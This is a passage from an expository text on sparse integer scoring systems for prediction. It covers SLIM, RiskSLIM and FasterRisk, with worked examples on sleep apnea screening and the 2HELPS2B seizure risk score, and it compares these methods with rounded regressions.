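A tight value of M_i can shorten the solver's search. The solver first solves a relaxed problem in which ψ_i need not be a whole number. In that problem, the patient with a total of −5 adds an error of only 5.5/40.5, or about 0.14. With a guessed M_i of 10,000, the same patient would add 0.0006, and misclassification would carry almost no penalty. The relaxed optimum is a lower limit for the real problem, because no whole-number table can do better. The solver then splits the problem into branches, such as tables with and without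 high blood pressure, and calculates a lower limit for each. It can discard any branch whose limit is worse than the best table found so far. Smaller constants raise the limits, so the solver can discard branches earlier. Once no branches remain, it has proved that its table is the best one. If time runs out first, the gap between the lowest remaining limit and the best table is the most that a longer search could gain.

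The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. However, Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite solver speedups of a thousand to a million times since the early 2000s, from better algorithms and faster computers combined, though they still consider large datasets a challenge.

Ustun and Rudin also describe a way to decide how some cases are classified before the main search. Suppose a known table has an objective value of 0.30. The solver forces one patient onto the opposite side of the threshold and solves the relaxed problem again. If even the relaxed optimum is now 0.32, no table that puts the patient on that side can be the best one, so the search no longer has to decide how to classify this patient. On records of 250 firms, some of which went bankrupt, this method decided more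 than 40% of the cases starting from a table without any points, and more than 80% starting from a good table.

### A small example, and what rounding does to it

An example with 27 invented patients is small enough to solve by trying every candidate scoring table. Each table uses two inputs, high blood pressure and snoring, to predict sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep.

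| High blood pressure | Snoring | Patients with apnea | Patients without apnea |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 | 3 |
| yes | no | 4 | 3 |
| no | yes | 2 | 3 |
| yes | yes | 8 | 3 |

If each input can have −2 to 2 points and λ_0 can be −3 to 3, there are 5 × 5 × 7 = 175 tables. Many of them describe the same rule, and leaving aside tables that give some patients a total of exactly zero, only 14 different rules remain. The best of these for each number of inputs are:

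| Inputs used | Best rule | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| none | predict apnea for everybody | 12 |
| one | predict apnea if blood pressure is high | 9 |
| two | require both findings, or accept either one | 10 |

Using blood pressure avoids three errors compared with using no inputs, so SLIM includes it if C_0 is below 3/27, or about 0.11. The best table gives 2 points for high blood pressure and has λ_0 = −1, so patients with high blood pressure total 1 and the others total −1. One point would not be enough, because the total would be exactly zero for patients with normal blood pressure if λ_0 = 0, and for those with high blood pressure if λ_0 = −1.

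A logistic regression on the same 27 patients gives

score = 1.39·(high blood pressure) + 0.69·(snoring) − 1.10

and predicts apnea if the score is above zero. High blood pressure alone gives 0.29 and snoring alone gives −0.41, so the regression makes the same nine errors as SLIM. Rounding to whole numbers turns the coefficients into 1, 1 and −1. Now patients with only high blood pressure and patients with only snoring both have a total of zero, and the model has to treat them alike. If it predicts apnea for neither group, it makes 10 errors, and if it predicts apnea for both, it also makes 10. The rounded model is less accurate than SLIM's and uses one more input.

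Rounding changes each coefficient separately, regardless of which patients cross the threshold as a result. Multiplying by ten first, as the developers of SAPS II did, preserves more of the original model. The coefficients become 14, 7 and −11, and the number of errors returns to nine, but the points are harder to add up. Snoring also stays in the table, although it changes no predictions. SLIM tests whole-number points directly on the patient data, so it doesn't have to correct a rounded model afterwards.

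### Turning requirements into constraints

Hospitals and other users often have operational constraints, requirements that a model must satisfy before anyone will use it. Because the integer program already contains variables for the errors and for the inputs in the table, most such requirements need only one more line:

| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| at most 20% false positives | sum of ψ_i over cases without the disease ≤ 0.20·(number of such cases) |
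| at most five inputs | α_1 + … + α_P ≤ 5 |
| no negative points for high blood pressure | λ_hypertension ≥ 0 |
| heart attack and high blood pressure only in a table with stroke | α_heart attack + α_hypertension ≤ 2·α_stroke |

In the last line, if stroke has no points, the right-hand side is 0 and neither of the other inputs can have points. If stroke has points, the right-hand side is 2 and the line allows both of the others to have points.

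Most other methods don't let users set a limit on false positives directly, since the smooth loss they minimize doesn't include a count of them. Users have to train many models with different settings and look for one that meets the limit.

Limits on signs are useful because related inputs can distort each other's coefficients. If two findings usually occur together, a model may give one too many points and the other negative points to compensate, which would give doctors good reason to distrust the result. For the pneumonia records, λ_asthma ≥ 0 would have ruled out negative points for asthma. But someone has to think of the constraint first, and nobody in the original study had noticed the similar pattern for chest pain.

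Users can also express soft preferences between inputs. If C_0 is 0.02 higher for one input than for another, SLIM will choose the input with the higher C_0 only if it adds at least two percentage points more training accuracy than the other. Ustun and Rudin suggest using the same approach for missing data. If 50 of 1,000 patients have no blood test and their results are filled in with estimates, adding 50/1,000 = 0.05 to the test's C_0 keeps the test out of the table unless it corrects more than 50 cases.

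Changing the list of allowed points produces other kinds of model. If each input can have only 0 or 1 point, the model is a rule such as "at least three of these five findings", which people can apply by counting. In another version, each number up to 10 carries a penalty of 0.01 and each number from 11 to 100 a penalty of 0.05, so the larger numbers appear only where they noticeably improve accuracy.

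### Screening for sleep apnea

Ustun and Rudin tried the method with doctors at the Massachusetts General Hospital sleep laboratory, who wanted a quick way to decide whom to test for sleep apnea. Most people with the condition don't know they have it, and diagnosing it usually takes a night in a sleep laboratory.

*Clinical Prediction Models for Sleep Apnea* (Ustun, Westover and colleagues, 2016) describes the 1,922 patients, all adults who had spent a night in the laboratory between January 2009 and June 2013. Sleep apnea, broadly defined to include mild cases, was present in 1,478 (77%) and absent in 444. Before the test, the patients had filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms and medical history, from which the researchers derived 33 yes-or-no inputs.

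The doctors required the model to find as many cases of apnea as possible with at most 20% false positives, use no more than five inputs, and agree with established medical knowledge about which factors raise the risk. The points could range from −10 to 10 and λ_0 from −100 to 100. To make SLIM detect as many cases as possible, Ustun and Rudin weighted the errors so that missing one patient with apnea counted as much as 444 false alarms. On its own, this weighting would have produced a table that predicted apnea for nearly everybody, but the limit on false positives prevented that. Ustun and Rudin set C_0 so low that it could not reduce accuracy, since the limit of five inputs already kept the table short.

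Ustun and Rudin estimated performance by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the patients into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They limited each solver run to one hour and compared SLIM with eight other methods. Lasso, Elastic Net and Ridge are logistic regressions with different penalties on large coefficients, and the first two can also set coefficients to zero. A support vector machine (SVM) finds a boundary that leaves a wide margin between the classes, and its kernel version allows curved boundaries. CART and C5.0 produce decision trees or lists of rules. Sensitivity is the medical name for the true positive rate.

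| Method | Size of final model | Sensitivity | False positives | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 inputs | 61.4% | 20.9% | all |
| Elastic Net | 3 inputs | 44.2% | 18.8% | all |
| Lasso | 3 inputs | 29.3% | 8.6% | all |
| Ridge | 30 inputs | 66.0% | 20.6% | false positives only |
| SVM, kernel | 33 inputs | 64.3% | 20.8% | false positives only |
| SVM, linear | 31 inputs | 62.7% | 19.8% | false positives only |
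| C5.0 rules | 26 rules | 84.0% | 43.0% | none |
| C5.0 tree | 39 leaves | 81.3% | 42.9% | none |
| CART tree | 8 leaves | 93.0% | 70.4% | none |

SLIM was about 3 points less sensitive than the kernel SVM and nearly 5 points less sensitive than Ridge, at almost the same false positive rate and with a small fraction of the inputs. This is a good result for a table that someone can fill in by hand.

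SLIM's 20.9% is above the 20% limit because the limit applies to the training patients, among whom the rate averaged 19.7%, and the rate can differ among new patients. Across the ten tests, the rate ranged from 15.0% to 30.4%. Each test part contained only about 44 patients without apnea, so one more false alarm raised the rate by more than two points. Ustun and Rudin allowed the other methods 20.9% as well. They noted that their way of choosing the other models may have favored those models, because it took into account the final versions, which were trained on all the patients.

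The low figures for Lasso and Elastic Net should be read with more caution. Of the 39,000 settings that Ustun and Rudin tried for Lasso, only 4.8% produced a model that met all three requirements. The best of these had a false positive rate of just 8.6%, far lower than the doctors had asked for, which explains part of its low sensitivity. Lasso's penalty also grows with the size of the coefficients, so a setting strong enough to eliminate most inputs also shrinks the remaining coefficients. Refitting a plain regression to the inputs Lasso selected is a common remedy and might have helped, but the comparison did not include it.

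Exact optimization mattered most when the table had to be very short, and the difference between SLIM and Lasso nearly disappeared with more inputs. Lasso and Elastic Net needed at least eight coefficients to match the sensitivity SLIM reached with five. Ustun, Westover and colleagues report that a Lasso model with nine inputs had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a false positive rate of 22.3%, compared with 64.2% and 23.0% for a SLIM table with ten inputs.

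The three-input Lasso model is also a real example of the trouble with rounding. Its rule is to predict apnea if

0.13·(snoring) + 0.12·(high blood pressure) − 0.26·(female) − 0.17 > 0

which is true only for men with both findings. Rounding these numbers directly turns them all into zeros. Multiplying by ten first gives 1, 1, −3 and −2, so a man with both findings has a total of exactly zero and the model no longer predicts apnea for anybody, unless someone also adjusts the threshold. Yet 2, 2, −2 and −3 would reproduce the original rule exactly.

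### Using the table, and a mistake in its summary

SLIM's final table predicts sleep apnea if the total is above 1:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

A 45-year-old man with normal blood pressure and a body mass index of 32 has 2 points, so the table predicts apnea. A 52-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 34 has 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 points, so the table does not predict apnea. A man with the same findings would have 6 points.

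SLIM could not halve the points, although they are all even, because halving would require a threshold of one half, and the threshold must also be a whole number. With points of 2, 2, 1, 1 and −3, the program would have to separate totals of 0 from totals of 1, and no whole number lies between them.

The doctors also put the table into words. For a man, their summary predicts apnea if he is 60 or over, has high blood pressure, or has a body mass index of at least 30. This is correct because each of these findings is worth at least 2 points. For a woman, the summary predicts apnea if she has a body mass index of at least 40 and either high blood pressure or an age of 60 or over.

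The summary for women is incomplete. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 24 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points, so the table predicts apnea but the summary does not. A woman needs at least 8 points to offset the −6 and pass the threshold. Age 60 or over and high blood pressure are worth 4 points each, and so is a body mass index of 40 or over, because it satisfies two rows. The correct rule for women is therefore at least two of these three findings.

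Ustun, Westover and colleagues print the same table in their journal article and repeat the same incomplete summary. The people who built and checked this five-line model misdescribed it twice, which suggests that even a very short table can be hard to grasp as a whole. But anyone with the table can find the mistake by adding three numbers. A screening program that used the summary instead of the table would miss some women whom the model flags, though neither paper reports how many.

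Changing the limit on false positives can change the entire table. With a limit of 40%, Ustun, Westover and colleagues obtained a table that assigns 2 points each for being 60 or over, having high blood pressure, having a body mass index of at least 25, and having one of at least 40, and −2 points for being female. The threshold was again 1. Users of a logistic regression can change the trade-off by moving the threshold, but users of SLIM have to solve a new optimization problem each time. To draw a ROC curve, the researchers therefore trained 19 tables for each model size.

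Allowing more inputs helped little. In the journal article, the ten-input table detected 64.2% of apnea cases with a false positive rate of 23.0%, compared with 61.6% and 20.8% for the five-input table. Medical history was much more useful than symptoms. SLIM tables limited to facts likely to appear in a medical record, such as age, sex and illnesses, had an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.670 for tables limited to symptoms and 0.785 for tables that could use both. A hospital could therefore screen its existing records automatically, without asking patients about their sleep.

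How informative a result is depends on how common apnea is among the people screened. Ustun, Westover and colleagues calculate that if 10% of a population has apnea, a positive result from the ten-input table raises a person's probability of having it to 23%, and a negative result lowers it to 5%. If 70% have it, a person with a negative result still has a 52% chance of having apnea. The researchers caution that the table may perform differently elsewhere, because the study's patients had all come to a specialist laboratory, mostly for suspected apnea.

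### Guarantees about accuracy

Two theorems bear on what whole-number points cost. The rounding bound concerns the training data. It starts from any linear classifier with fractional coefficients and gives a range of whole numbers that is certain to contain an equally accurate one. If the points can run from −Λ to Λ, it is enough that

Λ > X·√P / (2·d)

where X is the length of the longest input vector, P is the number of coefficients and d is the distance from the classifier's boundary to the closest training case. Intuitively, if every case is well away from the boundary, rounding can move the boundary a little without any case changing sides.

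For the regression on the 27 invented patients, counting λ_0 as a coefficient, P is 3, X is √3 and d is about 0.15. The formula gives 3/0.303, or about 9.9, so points from −10 to 10 are guaranteed to be enough. Points of 2 and −1 were enough here, so this range was much wider than necessary. A single case very close to the boundary can make the required range enormous. Ustun and Rudin therefore add a version that ignores the k − 1 closest cases when measuring the distance, which can cause up to k − 1 additional errors.

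The theorem guarantees only that a good whole-number table exists. Simple rounding may not find it, as the Lasso example shows. SLIM will find a table at least as accurate if the solver finishes and C_0 is small enough.

The generalization bound concerns new cases from the same population. With probability at least 1 − δ, every table in the allowed set satisfies

error on new cases ≤ training error + √[(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)]

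where K is the number of allowed tables. The more tables there are to choose from, the greater the risk that one of them fits the training data by luck. The logarithm makes this risk grow slowly, so a finite list of points gives a usable limit even when K is astronomically large.

In the sleep apnea study, 33 inputs with 21 possible coefficients each and 201 possible values of λ_0 give K = 21³³ × 201, whose natural logarithm is about 105.8. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, and with N = 1,922 the gap is √(108.8/3,844), or about 0.17. Limiting the table to five inputs reduces K to about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ and the gap to about 0.10. A high C_0 also limits the number of inputs, because a table with no inputs has an objective value of at most 1, so the best table has at most 1/C_0 inputs.

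This guarantee applies to overall error, which matters little here. With a training sensitivity of 62.0% and a false positive rate of 19.6%, the table misclassified about 34% of the patients. Predicting apnea for everybody would have misclassified only the 444 patients without it, or 23%, but would have been useless for screening.

Applying the same formula separately to patients with and without apnea gives limits for the two rates the doctors cared about. For five inputs, it allows a gap between training and new patients of about 0.11 in sensitivity, based on the 1,478 patients with apnea, and about 0.20 in the false positive rate, based on the 444 without. In the worst case, a table with 19.6% false positives in training could have nearly 40% among new patients. The average differences in cross-validation were only about one percentage point for each rate. The bound is much larger because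 it has to hold for every possible table at once, including the one that fits the training patients best by luck.

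## From point totals to probabilities

SLIM's sleep apnea table gives a yes or no, which is enough to decide whether to send someone to a sleep laboratory. Other decisions have more than two options. A neurologist needs an estimate of a patient's seizure risk because they might stop monitoring at 3%, keep monitoring at 25% and start drug treatment at 75%.

A risk score is a scoring system with a second table that converts totals into probabilities. In CHADS2, for example, a total of 0 points means a 1.9% risk of stroke, and a total of 6 means 18.2%. The 78-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke, who had 4 points, has a risk of 8.5%.

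Adding such a table to a SLIM model could work badly, because SLIM chooses its points for a single threshold, and the totals may rank patients poorly away from that threshold. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2019) therefore replace the 0–1 loss with the logistic loss used in logistic regression. They call the resulting model RiskSLIM, for risk-calibrated supersparse linear integer model.

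### Logistic loss instead of a count of errors

With labels y_i of +1 and −1 as before, RiskSLIM looks for the points that minimize

(average of log(1 + e^(−y_i·total_i)) over all cases) + C_0·(number of inputs with nonzero points)

The points must be whole numbers in a small range, such as −5 to 5, and users can add operational constraints as they can with SLIM. C_0 is now the most average loss that the method will accept to drop one input. A total converts into a probability by the formula

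risk = 1/(1 + e^(−total))

For a total of −2, e² is about 7.39, so the risk is 1/8.39, or 11.9%. The same calculation gives the other values:

| Total | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Each extra point multiplies the odds (the risk divided by one minus the risk) by e, or about 2.72.

For a patient who has the disease, the loss is 0.05 at a total of 3, 0.31 at 1, 1.31 at −1 and 5.01 at −5. SLIM would count −1 and −5 as one error each, but this loss is almost four times as large for the more confident mistake.

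Logistic loss favors probabilities that match observed frequencies. Suppose 100 patients have identical findings and 27 of them have the disease. Their average loss is 0.67 if the model gives them a total of −2, 0.58 for −1, and 0.69 for 0. The loss is lowest at −1 because that total converts to a probability of 27%. A short table can't match every group of patients this well, because it uses the same few point values for all of them.

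### Cutting planes

The logistic loss is curved, and an ordinary integer-programming solver needs linear formulas. The cutting-plane method gets around this by replacing the curve with flat pieces. As a function of the points, the loss has the shape of a bowl, and a plane that touches a bowl at one place lies below it everywhere else. The plane that touches the loss at the points λ^t is

plane(λ) = loss(λ^t) + gradient(λ^t)·(λ − λ^t)

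The highest of several such planes is an approximation that never exceeds the true loss. In each round, the solver finds the whole-number points with the lowest approximate loss. The program then calculates the true loss at those points and adds a plane that touches the true loss there.

A model with a single number shows the process. Ten patients share a finding, eight of them have the disease, and the model may give them any whole-number total λ from −5 to 5. With no penalty on inputs, the objective is

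loss = 0.8·log(1 + e^(−λ)) + 0.2·log(1 + e^λ)

When λ is a single number, the planes are tangent lines. The line at λ = 0 is 0.69 − 0.3λ, which is negative at λ = 3, 4 and 5. Because a loss can't be negative, the approximate loss is 0 at all three values. We can suppose that the solver picks 5.

| Round | Tangents at | Solver's choice | Approximate loss there | True loss there | Best true loss so far | Gap |
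|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 100% |
| 2 | 0, 5 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 23% |
| 3 | 0, 5, 1 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 13% |
| 4 | 0, 5, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0% |

The lowest approximate loss is a lower limit for the true loss of every allowed model. The last column is the optimality gap:

gap = (best value found − lower limit) / best value found

In this example, the method found the best total in round 2 but needed two more rounds to prove that it was the best. A gap of 23% therefore means that the method hasn't yet ruled out an improvement of that size, though the model may already be the best one.

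The program uses the patient data only to calculate a new plane, whereas SLIM's integer program has one error variable per patient. In tests with 10 inputs and between 1,000 and 10 million artificial cases, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of cases.

The method works less well with more inputs. Because the coefficients must be whole numbers, each round requires solving an integer program, which gets harder as the planes accumulate. If fractions were allowed, each round would be an easy linear problem. The solver also has to finish each integer program, because a partial solution doesn't give a valid lower limit. On 50,000 artificial cases with 20 inputs, the method stalled in round 86 and still had a poor model after six hours.

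Ustun and Rudin's lattice cutting plane algorithm avoids this by adding planes during a single branch-and-bound search. In each branch, the solver allows fractions and solves the resulting linear problem. If the answer includes 1.4 points for age, for example, the solver splits the branch into one with at most 1 point and one with at least 2. If all the points are whole numbers, the solver adds a plane there. The smallest lower limit among the open branches is valid for the whole problem, so the solver never has to finish one integer program before adding the next plane. On the same 50,000 cases, the lattice version found a model within 10% of the lowest possible loss in 9 minutes. According to the preprint of *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, it reached the best model after 234 minutes and spent the remaining time narrowing the gap.

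### Comparison with rounded regressions

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with rounded logistic regressions on six datasets, allowing five inputs, points from −5 to 5 and 20 minutes of computing. They measured calibration error as the average difference between the predicted risk and the observed frequency at each total. "Rescaled" means they enlarged the coefficients until the largest was 5 before rounding. The middle columns give calibration error and AUC on test data.

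| Prediction | Rounded | Rescaled and rounded | RiskSLIM | RiskSLIM's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 10.5%, 0.787 | 19.5%, 0.813 | 2.6%, 0.854 | 9.7% |
| Breast cancer | 10.5%, 0.832 | 16.2%, 0.846 | 5.0%, 0.843 | 0% |
| Poisonous mushroom | 22.1%, 0.890 | 8.0%, 0.951 | 1.8%, 0.989 | 0% |
| Arrest after prison | 7.3%, 0.555 | 24.2%, 0.692 | 2.4%, 0.699 | 3.9% |
| Spam | 15.0%, 0.620 | 29.5%, 0.875 | 11.7%, 0.928 | 27.8% |
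| Response to a sales call | 2.6%, 0.574 | 11.2%, 0.700 | 1.3%, 0.760 | 3.5% |

A low calibration error, such as the 2.6% for sales calls, doesn't show that a model can tell likely responders from unlikely ones. In the final version of the sales-call model, rounding had turned every coefficient into zero, so it predicted an 11.9% chance of a response for everyone. Its calibration was excellent because 11.3% of the people did respond.

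Rescaling keeps more inputs but distorts the probabilities. A coefficient of 1 becomes 5 points, and a total of 5 converts to a risk of 99.3% instead of 73.1%. This comparison is slightly unfair to rescaling, since refitting the conversion from totals to risks would correct much of the distortion. When Ustun and Rudin tried refitting, calibration improved, but in some models a higher total still went with a lower observed risk.

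More careful rounding came much closer to RiskSLIM's performance. Ustun and Rudin fitted 1,100 regressions with different penalties, rounded each one, and then adjusted one coefficient at a time until the loss stopped falling. The best model matched RiskSLIM's AUC on the income and sales call datasets and was better calibrated on the arrest dataset, with a calibration error of 1.4%. When models had to meet only simple requirements, exact optimization had a modest advantage over a thorough heuristic search.

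### A score for seizures in intensive care

The advantage was larger in a medical project with many requirements. Patients with brain injuries can have seizures without visible signs, so doctors monitor them with continuous electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Ustun and Rudin worked with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital on a score for the risk of a seizure in the next 24 hours. They used 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, with 87 inputs for each recording, and 12.5% of the recordings were followed by a seizure.

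The doctors wanted calibrated risks, because the choice of treatment depends on them. They also wanted at most six inputs, with signs that agree with medical knowledge. RiskSLIM produced this table:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| An EEG pattern repeating more than twice a second (2 Hz) | 1 |
| Isolated epileptiform discharges (spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| Lateralized or bilateral independent periodic discharges, or lateralized rhythmic delta activity | 1 |
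| Such a pattern with fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top | 1 |
| Earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

Doctors call the score 2HELPS2B, a mnemonic for the findings, from "2 Hz" to "2 points for brief discharges". The published risks match a constant λ_0 of −3. A patient with lateralized periodic discharges and an earlier seizure has 2 points, so the formula's total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the risk is 27%. Brief rhythmic discharges would raise the score to 4 and the risk to 73%. In cross-validation, the score had a calibration error of 2.7% and an AUC of 0.819.

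The doctors then asked for a quicker version. It could have at most four inputs and had to meet further conditions, such as using no more than two frequency cutoffs for any EEG pattern. Ustun and Rudin compared several ways of building it:

| Model | Inputs | Calibration error | AUC | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskSLIM | 4 | 2.5% | 0.801 | yes |
| Best of 1,100 regressions, carefully rounded | 3 | 2.8% | 0.745 | yes |
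| Regression, rounded | 2 | 7.0% | 0.743 | no |
| Regression, rescaled and rounded | 4 | 12.4% | 0.761 | no |
| Regression, every input worth 1 or −1 | 4 | 24.6% | 0.759 | no |
| Regression, not rounded | 4 | 4.4% | 0.742 | no |
| Regression, not rounded, any number of inputs | 26 | 2.7% | 0.845 | no |

The regression with four inputs had an AUC of only 0.742 before rounding, so rounding can't explain most of its deficit. The penalty that limited the number of inputs probably led to worse inputs or shrank their coefficients too much, as in the sleep apnea study. The results also varied between the five test groups, from 0.758 to 0.841 for RiskSLIM and from 0.713 to 0.805 for the best alternative that met all the requirements.

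The four-input score had an optimality gap of zero, so the doctors could attribute any remaining weakness to their own requirements and decide whether to relax them. With only the other methods, they might have concluded that no four-input score could do better than about 0.76. A fifth input would have raised the AUC to 0.816, but they didn't think this was worth the extra time at the bedside. The zero gap proves optimality only for the loss on the training data, so cross-validation was still necessary.

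### Testing 2HELPS2B on new patients

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) applied the six-input score to 2,111 other patients at six centers. The seizure rate was 22.3%, higher than in the original data.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
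| Observed, original patients | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Observed, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The AUC was 0.804. The calibration error was 4.0%, below the researchers' limit of 5%, although the 95% confidence interval reached 6.2%. From a score of 1 upward, the new patients had slightly more seizures than predicted. For a score of 2, the observed risk was 34% in both groups, which suggests a weakness in the formula rather than chance. RiskSLIM's predicted risk can only rise from 12% to 27% to 50%, because each point must multiply the odds by 2.72. A hospital could print the observed frequencies next to the scores instead of the predicted risks.

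Struck and colleagues also tested whether one hour of EEG is enough to calculate the score. Among patients without a seizure in that hour, 3.1% of those with a score of 0 had one later, compared with 12.0% of those with a score of 1 and 26.6% of those with 2 or more. The researchers recommend stopping after one hour for a score of 0, monitoring for 12 hours for a score of 1, and monitoring for at least 24 hours for higher scores. This could greatly reduce monitoring, since 42% of patients in the part of the study that examined timing had a score of 0. However, the evidence comes from past medical records, and the researchers assumed that any finding not recorded was absent.

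*Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* reports an AUC of 0.81 for the score, compared with 0.65 for clinical factors without EEG. A model with all the EEG and clinical factors reached 0.84, which was not significantly better.

### FasterRisk

RiskSLIM becomes slow when there are many inputs or the inputs resemble each other. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster method that doesn't prove its solution is optimal. The method has three steps.

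It begins with a beam search for a good model with fractional coefficients. The program tries each input alone and keeps the ten best models. It then adds each remaining input to each of the ten, refits the coefficients, and again keeps the ten best, repeating this step until the models reach the allowed size. The search can miss the best set of five inputs if no part of that set looks promising earlier.

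Next, the program builds a pool of alternative models. It replaces one input in the best model with another and keeps the new model if its loss is at most 30% higher. The limit is adjustable.

Finally, the program turns each model in the pool into whole numbers. It multiplies the coefficients by about 20 different values of a multiplier m, from 1 up to the value that makes the largest coefficient 5, and rounds each version. It then keeps the version with the lowest loss. The conversion formula divides by m again:

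risk = 1/(1 + e^(−total/m))

The regression on the 27 invented sleep apnea patients shows why multiplying before rounding helps. Its coefficients were 1.39 for high blood pressure and 0.69 for snoring, with a constant of −1.10. Rounding these numbers directly gave 1, 1 and −1. Multiplying them by 3 first gives 4.17, 2.07 and −3.30, which round to 4, 2 and −3.

| Findings | Patients with apnea | Risk with 1, 1, −1 | Risk with 4, 2, −3 and m = 3 |
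|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 27% | 27% |
| Snoring only | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| High blood pressure only | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Both | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The user still adds small whole numbers and looks up the risk, but each point now multiplies the odds by 1.40 instead of 2.72, so the predicted risks can match the data more closely.

FasterRisk also rounds more carefully than this example. It rounds one coefficient at a time, choosing whichever coefficient and direction do the least harm given the rounding so far. Liu and colleagues proved a limit on the damage:

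increase in total loss ≤ √[N·(sum of (l_i·x_ij)²·u_j·(1 − u_j) over all cases i and inputs j)]

Here u_j is the fractional part of coefficient j, and l_i limits how quickly the loss for case i can change. The product u_j·(1 − u_j) is zero when the coefficient is a whole number and largest when it is halfway between two whole numbers.

FasterRisk and RiskSLIM each had 15 minutes per model. RiskSLIM finished models of every size on the small breast cancer dataset. It ran out of time with more than four inputs on the income data, more than three on a set of bank records, more than two on the COMPAS records of repeat offending, and more than one on FICO's credit data. FasterRisk generally finished much sooner and had the highest test AUC on all six datasets in the main comparison. Its lead was largest on COMPAS and FICO, where many inputs are closely related, and it stayed ahead when RiskSLIM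 had an hour. Part of the lead comes from FasterRisk's multiplier, which allows models that RiskSLIM can't represent.

RiskSLIM is still the better choice when a model has to meet complicated requirements. FasterRisk limits the number of inputs and the range of each coefficient, but its optimization problem can't include rules such as "use this input only together with that one", and it can't prove that no better model exists.

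The pool lets users choose among tables instead of seeing only a single optimal one. Liu and colleagues print two tables for the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. The tables are almost equally accurate overall, with test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859, but they can give noticeably different risks for the same patient. They share four of their five inputs. The fifth is an oval shape in the first table, which subtracts 2 points, and an age of at least 45 in the second, which adds 1 point. For a 65-year-old woman with an oval lesion that has a clearly defined edge, the first table gives −4 points and a risk of 14%, while the second gives −1 point and a risk of 22%.

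### Choosing cutoffs along with the points

Age is continuous, so turning it into yes-or-no inputs requires cutoffs. Developers can give the program a separate input for each candidate cutoff, such as "45 or over" and "60 or over", and let the optimization choose, instead of fixing one in advance. The second breast table takes this approach, giving 0 points below 45, 1 point from 45 to 59, and 1 + 3 = 4 points from 60. RiskSLIM can also limit the number of cutoffs, for example to three for age. However, neighboring cutoffs produce nearly identical inputs, which make RiskSLIM's search much slower.

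Many hospital scores also sort the totals into categories. In *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) choose the points and the category limits in one integer program. They apply this to a Johns Hopkins tool that rates hospital patients' risk of falling as low, medium or high. If a patient received special precautions and didn't fall, nobody knows whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. The researchers therefore train only on patients who fell despite precautions, whom they label high risk, and patients who stayed safe without intensive precautions, whom they label low risk.

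With no examples of medium risk, the program could move the two limits together until the middle category practically disappeared. A minimum distance between them prevents this, such as the 8 points that an existing tool might use. The method also makes serious mistakes cost more:

cost = ω·(number of categories by which the rating is off)^q

The weight ω is larger for ratings that are too low. With q = 2 and weights of 3 for too low and 1 for too high, rating a high-risk patient as low gives a penalty of 3·2² = 12, while the opposite mistake gives a penalty of 4. Hospitals can also limit how much the new points differ from the old ones, since staff may accept a revision more readily than a new tool.

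Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, start from the decisions that follow from a score. If a doctor treats everyone whose risk is at least p, the net benefit is

net benefit = (true positives)/N − (false positives)/N · p/(1 − p)

A doctor who treats patients with a risk of at least 20% accepts up to four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 as much as a true positive. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that a score flags 80 of them along with 200 healthy people. Its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.20·0.25 = 0.03. The net benefit is 0 for treating nobody and 0.10 − 0.90·0.25 = −0.125 for treating everybody, so the score is worth using.

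Chi and Birbil's method maximizes a weighted sum of net benefits over several values of p, minus a penalty for each input. It learns one set of points and a separate cutoff for each p. With a single p, this amounts to SLIM with unequal weights for the two kinds of error. The cutoffs divide the totals into bands, and each band gets one probability, so the risks don't have to follow the logistic curve. The method uses a randomized search when the data are too large for exact optimization.

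Chi and Birbil report that the method was competitive with or better than SLIM, RiskSLIM, logistic regression and decision trees on eight public datasets and a large credit dataset. Its users have to choose the relevant values of p and their weights before training. With RiskSLIM or FasterRisk, a hospital can choose its treatment threshold after training and change it without building a new table.

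## How much accuracy short integer models give up

In most published comparisons on named facts about people or firms, a short table of points is at most a few percentage points less accurate than a complex classifier. When the data are raw images or sound, a table that assigns points to single measurements hardly works at all.

### Eight public datasets

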